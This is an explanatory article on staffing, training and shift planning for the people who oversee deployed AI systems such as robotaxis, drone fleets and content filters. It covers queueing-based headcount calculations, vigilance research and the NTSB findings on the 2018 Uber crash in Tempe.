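# Staffing, training and qualification of people who oversee deployed AI

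## What human overseers do and what a staffing decision settles

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means watching, helping, checking or stopping it while it is in use. Companies and public bodies assign people to this work wherever software acts with some independence, from driverless taxis and drones to social media platforms and trading desks. An *overseer* is a person assigned to this work, such as a control-room employee who responds when a driverless taxi cannot find its way round a fallen tree.

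*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, in which somebody has to appoint people, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Its framework also covers developers who look for slow changes in a model's behaviour and compliance officers who enforce contracts and regulations. Shifts, ratios and breaks matter most for the overseers on duty who can still change what the system does before harm occurs.

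### Four kinds of oversight work

What brings the person in varies from job to job, and most of the differences in staffing follow from it.

Some overseers watch one system the whole time. A *safety driver* sits in a test vehicle, watches the automated driving and takes over when it fails, for instance by braking when the car does not slow for a cyclist. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require this driver to be able to take control at any time. The car may give no warning of a fault, so the driver has to notice it unaided.

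Other overseers act only when a machine requests help. When a driverless car cannot interpret its surroundings, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who may tell it which side of some roadworks to pass. This is called *remote assistance* because the person gives advice from a distance while the vehicle keeps control of the driving. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its assistants' job this way in *Advice, not control* (2026), adding that they do not monitor any car continuously and that the car can reject their suggestions. *Remote driving* means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from a distance, as when an employee moves a stuck car to the kerb. Tesla allows its remote staff to do this at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a Senate inquiry into seven companies. The boundary between the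 two is open to dispute. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving.

Drone coordinators do similar work. In the pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, coordinators relaunched drones after charging, replanned their routes, and took manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS. Each drone needed a coordinator's attention slightly more often than once every four and a half minutes.

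Software flags posts that may break a platform's rules, and a content moderator works through the queue, deciding on each post in turn. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that moderators must judge each item within seconds. They have to work this fast because the queue is long. A single post can usually wait a little, though a harmful one may stay visible in the meantime.

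In the fourth kind of work, the overseer responds to alerts and can stop the system. A trading monitor at a financial firm sees a warning when an algorithm sends orders unusually fast or passes a loss limit, and can then cancel the orders or switch the algorithm off. Unlike a stuck robotaxi, which stands still until help arrives, a faulty trading algorithm keeps trading until somebody acts.

Real jobs mix these kinds of work. The *FleetScape* coordinators could put off replanning a route, but they had to deal with a collision warning before other work. An organisation that staffs such a job for its routine part will have too few people when urgent work arises.

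### The five parts of a staffing decision

A staffing decision fixes the headcount per shift, the expertise of the overseers, their hours and breaks, their backup, and their authority to intervene.

Headcount is usually easiest to understand as a *supervision ratio*, the number of systems in operation for each overseer on duty. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant if every car is on the road and fewer if some are parked. *Fan-out* is the largest number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any waiting too long. If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of a coordinator's time, one coordinator can serve ten drones, provided the drones take turns.

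Calls for help may overlap, so planners also look at *utilisation*, the share of working time an overseer spends on tasks. An assistant who spends 15 minutes of an hour on calls has a utilisation of 25%. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimated that one operator serving ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate extrapolates from a single robot, and according to the paper, such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they wait.

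Lawmakers sometimes set a *staffing minimum*, which is either a legal floor on the number of overseers or a legal cap on the supervision ratio. Global Times reported that Chinese guidelines from 2023 call for at least one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis. *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the text as a trial version.

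Expertise includes knowing both the task and how the particular system fails. An experienced radiologist may know a great deal about scans but little about which images mislead the software. A *qualification minimum* is the minimum licence, education, training or testing that the law requires of an overseer. For example, the California DMV lets a company use a remote assistant only if the assistant holds a valid driver's licence and is trained and certified for the type of request in question.

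Hours and breaks matter because people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. An inspector looking for the occasional cracked bottle on a conveyor belt, for example, misses more of them late in a long watch than at the start. Gaube and colleagues include long passive monitoring among the tasks people are poorly suited to. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. These are recommendations for self-assessment, and the checklist gives no figures for how long a shift or pause should be.

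Backup can mean a more experienced colleague who takes over a hard case. Waymo has a special team for this, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes its members as the company's most experienced assistants, who deal with police, collisions and towing. Backup can also mean *human redundancy*, which is assigning two or more people to the same check so that one can catch what another misses, as when two officials separately review a decision to withdraw someone's benefits. The EDPS checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects, along with a procedure for settling disagreements.

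A second checker does not simply double the protection, because people may put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, an effect called *social loafing*. Two clerks who must both sign an invoice may each read it less carefully because the other will read it too. Gaube and colleagues found a related risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. When they wrote down who did what, they saw that each overseer might leave the responsibility to the other. This was a planning exercise, so it does not show how often the problem occurs at work.

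An overseer's authority is what they may do without asking anyone. A moderator may be free to remove a post but have no say over the filter that keeps letting such posts through. Under the EDPS checklist, operators should have formal "stop-the-line" authority, meaning that anyone who suspects a wider fault can pause the entire system without fear of reprisal. The authority also has to work in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work.

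### How the kind of work changes the people needed

Suppose a town runs 30 automated shuttles. In the first year, the software sometimes loses track of its lane without warning, and a person has about a second to correct it. The town needs 30 safety drivers on every shift, one in each shuttle, and more to cover breaks. Moving the drivers to a control room would not reduce the number needed, because a driver checking one shuttle would miss a failure in another. Remote control would also add a delay. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, so receiving a picture and sending back a command would take roughly a third of the time available.

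In the second year the engineers improve the software so that a shuttle recognises when it is stuck, pulls over and waits. Each shuttle requests help twice an hour, and each request takes three minutes to resolve. This adds up to 180 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy three people fully. The town puts five on duty, a utilisation of 60%, so that someone is usually free. If six shuttles call at once, one waits and its passengers lose a few minutes.

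The skills required have changed along with the number. A safety driver needs quick reactions and a feel for the vehicle, while a remote assistant has to understand an unfamiliar street from camera images, give a clear instruction, and then do the same for another street.

The whole saving depends on the vehicle being able to stop safely. Engineers and regulators call a safe stop a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot continue. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing has not reached this condition, and its passengers need help at once. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that the companies' assurances are based on the assumption that the car can get to a safe place without advice.

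The same 30 shuttles could also call for the other two kinds of work. If the town wants someone to review a recording of every hard braking event, the recordings can wait until morning, and one reviewer working office hours may be enough. If it wants someone to halt the entire fleet when a bad software update reaches the road, the size of the fleet hardly affects the headcount, because one person could stop 30 shuttles or 300. But someone must always be at the desk, with a substitute ready and permission to act without waiting for a manager.

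### Why headcount alone says little

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Having enough people on a roster doesn't guarantee any of these. The supervision ratio is the same whether five overseers are well trained and have time to think or are newcomers without permission to stop anything.

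Poland's public employment service shows how several shortcomings can affect one job at the same time. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received, and advisers at every office had the formal right to change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them to do so. Hiring more advisers might have eased the workload, but those managers could still have stopped them from overruling the system.

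*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of research on people who direct groups of robots, reports that performance suffers under very low workload as well as very high workload. Assigning too many overseers to prevent overload can therefore leave them bored. If the town had put 15 assistants on duty for its 180 minutes of hourly work, each would have been busy for 12 minutes an hour. Sterz and colleagues consider a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person cannot stay focused, and conclude that such oversight ultimately fails.

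People stop looking out of boredom, but also out of *automation complacency*, which means checking a system less closely than one should because it has been reliable. A clerk who has found no mistake in 500 automated payments may approve the next one unread. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system performs well, and that carelessness can become a habit when nothing bad follows. Rest helps a tired overseer, but it does not remove the clerk's reason for complacency, because the system's record is unchanged. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was in the seat but, according to the EDPS, was watching a television show on a phone.

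Adding people may also be the wrong remedy. The EDPS checklist considers a system badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and advises against putting it into use until its makers have dealt with the risk. For systems that are fit for use, the number of overseers means little without the reasoning behind it. The California DMV requires that reasoning from companies with remote assistants, which must describe how they assign requests and how they work out how many assistants have to be available at a given time.

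## Calculating how many overseers are needed

How planners calculate headcount depends on how machines are assigned to overseers. If each overseer has a fixed set of machines, planners work out how many one person can oversee, called the fan-out. If overseers share the whole fleet and whoever is free takes the next request, planners use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Both methods require knowing how often a machine requires a person and how long the person takes.

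### How many machines one person can handle

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably on its own, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long each intervention takes. A drone with a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of one minute takes up a tenth of its operator's time. In general, each machine uses IT/(NT + IT) of one person, and fan-out is the number of these shares that add up to a whole person:

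fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

For the drones this is 9/1 + 1 = 10. At any moment nine are flying alone and the operator is helping the tenth.

The formula comes from research on robot interfaces at Brigham Young University. A robot usually becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time until effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. The choice of minimum affects the result, so a warehouse that accepts a robot working at half speed will calculate a higher fan-out than one that insists on full speed, even with the same robot. Designers can also lengthen neglect time without gaining anything. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it covers less ground.

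Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Their first volunteers were students paid a flat fee, and some barely tried, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people competed, each with 18 robots available. On average, 1.46 robots were moving at a time when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned a path around the obstacles they could see. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.09.

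The researchers could not time what went on in a player's head, so they calculated the interaction effort from the fan-out and the time each robot stayed active. All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, the effort should be the same for each. In the first races it was, apart from differences small enough to be chance. When the researchers reduced the screen resolution and players had to scroll, effort rose by 25% to 46%, and the simplest robots no longer fitted the pattern.

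Neglect time proved hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot in the maze, gave it a goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. These times consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because players saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or gave the robot only short trips because they did not trust it. A company that times its vehicles on a test track could make the same mistake. The simulated robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expect people to trust real ones less.

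### Time that machines spend waiting

In practice drones do not take turns perfectly, and if two need help at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes on average before it gets attention, the estimate falls from ten drones to four, because 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

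A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with flying or military experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The researchers also varied the scheduling display. The plainest version was a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

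Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits from the busier sessions into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Another display pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough.

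The extended formula is also deliberately conservative. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula counts those minutes twice, as waiting time for one drone and as interaction time for the other. By contrast, the minutes in which nobody notices a problem are really lost. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

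### How busy an overseer should be

At the fan-out of ten drones, the operator is always busy, with no spare time for even a small delay. Planners often aim to keep operators busy at most 70% of the time, which would mean seven drones.

Several experiments suggest that performance worsens at around 70% utilisation. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis cite a 1978 study of air traffic control in which delays grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. They also cite a 2007 study in which people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%, and a later drone study with a similar result.

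Part of this effect comes from queueing and would occur even if people never tired. If one overseer handles one-minute requests that arrive at random, the standard single-queue model gives an average wait of one minute at 50% utilisation, a little over two minutes at 70%, four at 80% and nine at 90%. The delay grows so fast that it looks like a threshold, although the overseer works just as quickly at 90% as at 50%.

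Human error may rise steadily with workload, without a threshold. Lee and colleagues asked 28 students to set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds. The estimated chance of an error rose in a straight line with utilisation, the share of time a student had been busy, from about 28% at one-third utilisation to about 36% at 90%. The researchers measured utilisation from the start of each break, so it rose the longer a student worked without another one. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a heavy load from that of time since the last rest. Lee and colleagues found no sign that errors built up over a session, but sessions lasted 20 minutes at most, so this is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

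*Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020), a Duke University report for the US Department of Transportation, recommends avoiding sustained utilisation above 70%, and also below 30%, because overseers with too little to do get bored. The researchers built a computer model of a dispatcher for a toll road in North Carolina and adjusted it until working dispatchers found it realistic. The simulated dispatcher was busy about 76% of the time on a normal day without autonomous vehicles, and busier during emergencies such as a hurricane evacuation. Adding even four or five conversations a day about individual autonomous vehicles and three brief checks an hour on truck convoys would probably overload one person. Hiring a second dispatcher would solve that problem, but the two might have to share all the tasks, because if each specialised,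 one could end up with too little to do.

The 70% figure is a reasonable starting point for one person with a steady stream of short tasks. The evidence comes mostly from simulations with students or trainees, and it does not establish 70% as a sharp cutoff between safe and dangerous.

### A pool of overseers who share a fleet

Remote assistance centres usually work as a pool. The standard model is Erlang C, an early telephone formula for the chance that a caller has to wait. Its only inputs are the load and the number of agents on duty.

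Take a fleet of 300 vehicles, each of which requests help once every two hours. The centre receives 150 requests an hour, and each takes one minute on average. This comes to 150 minutes of work an hour, or a load of 2.5 busy agents. Two agents would fall further behind every hour, so the centre needs at least three. If *a* is the load and *c* the number of agents, the calculation has three steps:

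1. Add up aᵏ/k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. With four agents this is 1 + 2.5 + 3.125 + 2.604 = 9.23.
2. Multiply aᶜ/c! by c/(c − a). This is 1.628 × 4/1.5 = 4.34.
3. Divide the result of step 2 by the sum of both results. This is 4.34/13.57 = 0.32, so 32% of requests wait.

The average wait over all requests is this chance multiplied by the handling time and divided by (c − a), which gives 0.32 × 60/1.5, or about 13 seconds. The same steps for other numbers of agents give these results:

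| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 84 seconds |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 5% | under 1 second |

Adding a fourth agent makes a large difference, but adding a sixth saves only about two seconds. Whether those seconds matter depends on where the vehicles wait. A car in a parking bay can easily wait 13 seconds, but one stopped across a tram line may not be able to.

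Large pools are more efficient because lulls in one part of the fleet partly offset random peaks in another. The usual rule of thumb, square-root staffing, is to cover the load and add a reserve proportional to the square root of the load. With six agents for a load of 2.5, the reserve is 3.5, or about 2.2 times that square root. For a fleet four times as large, with a load of 10, the rule gives 10 + 2.2 × √10, or about 17 agents, compared with 24 for four separate centres of six. With 17 agents, only 3% of requests would wait, according to the Erlang C formula.

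A large pool of overseers can also be busier without causing long queues. Thirteen overseers with a load of 10 are busy 77% of the time, yet the average wait is about six seconds. With a single overseer who was equally busy, a vehicle would wait more than three minutes. The main reason to keep staff in a big centre only about 70% busy is therefore to limit the strain on them.

Six agents for 300 vehicles is a supervision ratio of 50 vehicles per agent. *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) reports research led by Coventry University that puts the limit at five self-driving vehicles per person. The two figures describe different work, because an agent in the pool attends to a vehicle only after it calls, while a person monitoring five vehicles also has to watch them between calls.

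### When many vehicles need help at once

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, so one vehicle's trouble does not make another's more likely. A power cut, a flood or a faulty software update breaks this assumption.

At normal demand in the example, the six agents are busy 42% of the time and hardly any vehicle waits. If demand quadruples, the centre receives 600 requests an hour but the agents can answer only 360, so the backlog grows by 240 every hour. A vehicle that calls at the end of the first hour waits about 40 minutes. Even if demand then returns to normal, the agents need more than another hour to clear the backlog.

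Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power failure affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and that the delays in some cases added to the congestion. Its account of the spike does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

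Some robotaxis also blocked others, which meant staff might have to free particular cars first, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who takes the oldest request may find that the car cannot move until a colleague has dealt with the one in front. A request that would otherwise take a minute then takes longer, while the queue is growing.

It therefore makes sense to set headcount by the worst event the organisation intends to handle. Suppose a blackout causes 60 of the 300 vehicles to call within the same minute, creating 60 minutes of work. Six agents would need ten minutes to clear it, even if no other vehicle called. If no vehicle may wait more than about two minutes for a solution, the centre needs 30 agents. On a normal day, those 30 would be busy only 8% of the time, far below the level at which boredom sets in. Managers could give them other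 work to drop in an emergency, but the EDPS checklist advises against other duties during oversight. Managers could also keep reserves on call, if they can reach a desk fast enough, or take vehicles off the road before a storm.

Queueing theory can also handle requests that arrive in batches. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) applies it to a remote support centre for vehicles. In the system the paper envisages, a vehicle that predicts trouble simulates several ways the next moments could unfold and sends them all at once to different people, so that it has a set of answers before it reaches the spot. The same mathematics applies when one cause makes many vehicles request help at the same time.

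One study found that the number of staff needed grows more slowly than the number of batches, but in direct proportion to their size. If batches arrive twice as often, the centre needs less than twice as many people, but if each batch is twice as large, it needs exactly twice as many. A planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

Suppose the 300 vehicles still make 150 requests an hour, but in 15 batches of ten. The average load remains 2.5 busy agents, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the load typically varies from that average, rises from 1.6 to 3.7. With the same reserve of 2.2 standard deviations, the centre needs 11 agents instead of six. Daw and colleagues offer this kind of approximation as a guide to intuition and warn that it may fail when requests are rare.

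They also calculated staffing levels from public data. For a fleet of 1,000 New York taxis, the centre needed no more people than there were vehicles, even when each call for help went to about 500 people. Los Angeles needed only 1.8 times as many staff as Minneapolis, although people there drive about twice as many miles a year. The demand figures are probably too low. The taxi calculation used General Motors' 2018 record of one disengagement, when the automated driving gives up control, every 5,205 miles. A taxi driving 70,000 miles a year would therefore make about 13 calls a year. But driverless cars also call to confirm what they already plan to do, as in San Francisco, and disengagement reports from test drives do not measure how often that happens.

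In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues argue for a nationwide remote monitoring system modelled on air traffic control. A national pool would help in a local blackout, because agents who normally serve other cities could take calls from the affected one. It would help much less if a bad update reached every city at once.

### From posts to employees

These formulas give the number of people on duty at any one time, and an organisation has to employ several times as many. A post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. A full-time employee on a 40-hour contract averages perhaps 34 hours a week after 20 days of leave, ten public holidays, five days of sickness and four days of training a year. Dividing 168 by 34 gives 4.9, so each post needs about five employees. Planners call this ratio the relief factor.

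Six posts therefore require about 30 employees, and the roughly 70 assistants Waymo has on duty at any time would imply about 350, if its staff work similar hours. If overseers spend one hour of each eight-hour shift on breaks away from the screen, they are available for just under 30 hours a week, and the number of employees needed per post rises from about 5 to 5.6. A fleet that makes fewer trips at night can employ fewer overseers by running smaller night shifts, provided that the smaller shift can still cope with a blackout.

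### What the calculations leave out

An overseer who switches to another vehicle must first work out where it is and what it was trying to do. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this switching time from the rest of the interaction time, because mouse clicks do not show when a person has understood a situation. Olsen and Wood found indirect signs of it when they changed the speed of the robots that bounced off obstacles. At lower speeds, each player kept more robots going and the calculated effort per robot rose, probably because players had more robots to keep track of and switched between them more.

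Even a little time spent switching between tasks can make waits much longer. If each one-minute request in the example takes 20 seconds longer, the load rises from 2.5 to 3.3 agents. With four agents on duty, the average wait rises from 13 seconds to 79. A planner who times requests only from the first click to the last would miss those 20 seconds.

Mistakes also create extra work. Erlang C counts every answered request as solved, but a vehicle that receives a wrong instruction may call again or need a rescue crew. If one answer in ten leads to another call, demand rises by about 11%. As the load grows, tired or hurried agents may make more mistakes, which lead to more calls. Erlang C cannot show this effect because it uses a fixed handling time and number of requests.

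The calculations also cover only known problems. A car that misreads a sign and doesn't detect the error sends no request, and in the records its undisturbed trip looks like a long neglect time. Finding such faults takes additional staff time. If the centre checks each of the 300 vehicles for ten seconds once an hour, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour, which is most of another agent's time. A fault that begins just after a check can still continue for almost an hour, and an agent may not recognise it in ten seconds.

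## Safety drivers in test vehicles and the limits of continuous attention

Every test car needs its own safety driver, so staffing numbers are easy to work out and no car has to wait for a person to become available. The weak point is the driver's attention, because the driver may have nothing to do for an hour and then have only a second or two to notice and correct a mistake.

### How detection falls during a watch

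Research on this problem began in the Second World War. British airmen who searched for German submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best shift length for radar operators.

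Mackworth's volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on keeping tank crews alert. Many later experiments found the same pattern. Detection typically stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half the loss came in the first 15.

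*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, includes results from three laboratories where people had to spot about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 minutes in the other.

People who miss more signals do not necessarily see less well. They may want to be surer before they react. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing correct detections, or hits, with false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell a signal from a harmless event:

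d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a safety driver takes over in 80% of the cases where the car makes a mistake and in 5% of the false alarms, where it only seems to. Sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. An hour later, the driver takes over in 66% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, so sensitivity is 0.41 + 2.05, again about 2.5. The driver can tell real mistakes from false alarms about as well as before but has become more reluctant to take over.

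Researchers have disagreed about which change is responsible since 1963, when one experiment pointed to greater reluctance and another to lower sensitivity. According to *The vigilance decrement*, some early researchers thought that reluctance mattered more when events came slowly and sensitivity when they came fast, but recent work has challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two changes.

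An employer would respond differently depending on why a safety driver failed to take over. A reluctant driver may need to be assured that nobody will criticise an unnecessary takeover. Rest is the obvious remedy for fading perception, and someone has to notice when a driver is looking at a phone.

People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the signals are rare, and they also do worse when many harmless events surround each signal. A safety driver in a city faces both difficulties, passing hundreds of pedestrians who stay on the pavement before one steps into the road. Short signals are also easier to miss than those that last up to about four seconds, and many traffic hazards are shorter than that.

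*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first trained with many signals later did better than others, even after signals became rare. Drivers may therefore benefit from practising with many staged faults on a closed track before they go onto the road, although these experiments do not show that the benefit lasts for months.

The times measured in the laboratory do not apply directly to driving on a street. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, people showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment with three displays, performance fell from the first signal onward. Driving through a city is more varied than watching a pointer, so a safety driver may stay alert for longer than Mackworth's volunteers did, but these results do not establish a safe shift length.

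### What breaks and feedback restore

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect, so reminding drivers to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

Short breaks can also help people stay attentive. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which *The vigilance decrement* describes, people watched for double steps on a clock-like device and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption missed more double steps and responded more slowly to the light over time. Both effects were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. In another 1958 study, McCormack interrupted people after 40 minutes of watching. Their reactions became faster again, and they improved more after a longer interruption.

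A 30-second break after every five minutes of watching takes up about 9% of working time. Alternating half-hours of work and rest takes up far more, and would need two drivers to keep one on watch. But a safety driver cannot stop watching a moving car for 30 seconds, so either the car has to park or a colleague with access to the steering wheel and brakes has to take over. Rotating two qualified drivers solves this only if they stop to change seats, and much of the decline in attention seen in laboratories may already have happened by the end of a 30-minute turn.

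A camera that detects when a driver looks away and sounds an alarm gives immediate feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers. It cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, so it is better suited to catching phone use than to preventing the slower decline in attention.

### Why a better system gets less attention

Breaks do little about automation complacency, which depends on the car's record and not on how tired the driver is.

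*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the fatal crash in Tempe, summarises the evidence on complacency. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency tends to be weaker in simple tasks, and people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail.

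If safety drivers catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves, some of the safety gain is lost. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 1,000 miles. Engineers then reduce mistakes to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver now catches only 80%, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 5,000 miles. Uncorrected mistakes have become only five times rarer, although the software makes 100 times fewer mistakes.

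Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance have the same difficulty. These cars steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch constantly. The NTSB named driver inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the NTSB chairman's testimony to the US Senate, concludes that drivers perform poorly at tasks that require passive vigilance. Professional safety drivers have more training than car owners but perform the same kind of task.

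### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The only person in the car was a safety driver.

The software detected Herzberg but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video:

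| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The software first detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have Herzberg in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
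| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With these protections limited or disabled, Uber depended on the safety driver to intervene.

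The driver's phone was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes. In the last three minutes, the driver glanced towards it 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The longest glance of the trip, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile.

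The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. It concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

According to the NTSB's final report, the driver's shift began at 7:30 p.m., almost two and a half hours before the crash at 9:58. TTNews' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* put the crash about 45 minutes after the start of the shift, but that is the time the driver had spent driving, including manual driving at Uber's site. The car had been driving itself without interruption for about 19 minutes before the crash.

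A vigilance decrement does not explain this case well, although nineteen minutes is long enough for one to appear in many laboratory tasks. The show was already playing on the driver's phone before the car reached a public road, and the 26.5-second glance came about a quarter of an hour after that. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. A shorter shift would probably not have stopped the driver from using the phone.

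### From two people to one

When the driver joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. The other, whom Uber called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, checked the car's planned path and noted unusual events, such as unexpected software behaviour.

In September and October 2017, Uber combined the jobs of driver and event tagger. It had installed a tablet that could record an event with one or two touches, and told the NTSB that this made tagging simple enough for the driver to take on. It described the change as an operational decision that let it put more test vehicles on the road. The driver in the Tempe crash had started training as an event tagger and switched to training for the single-person role on 25 October.

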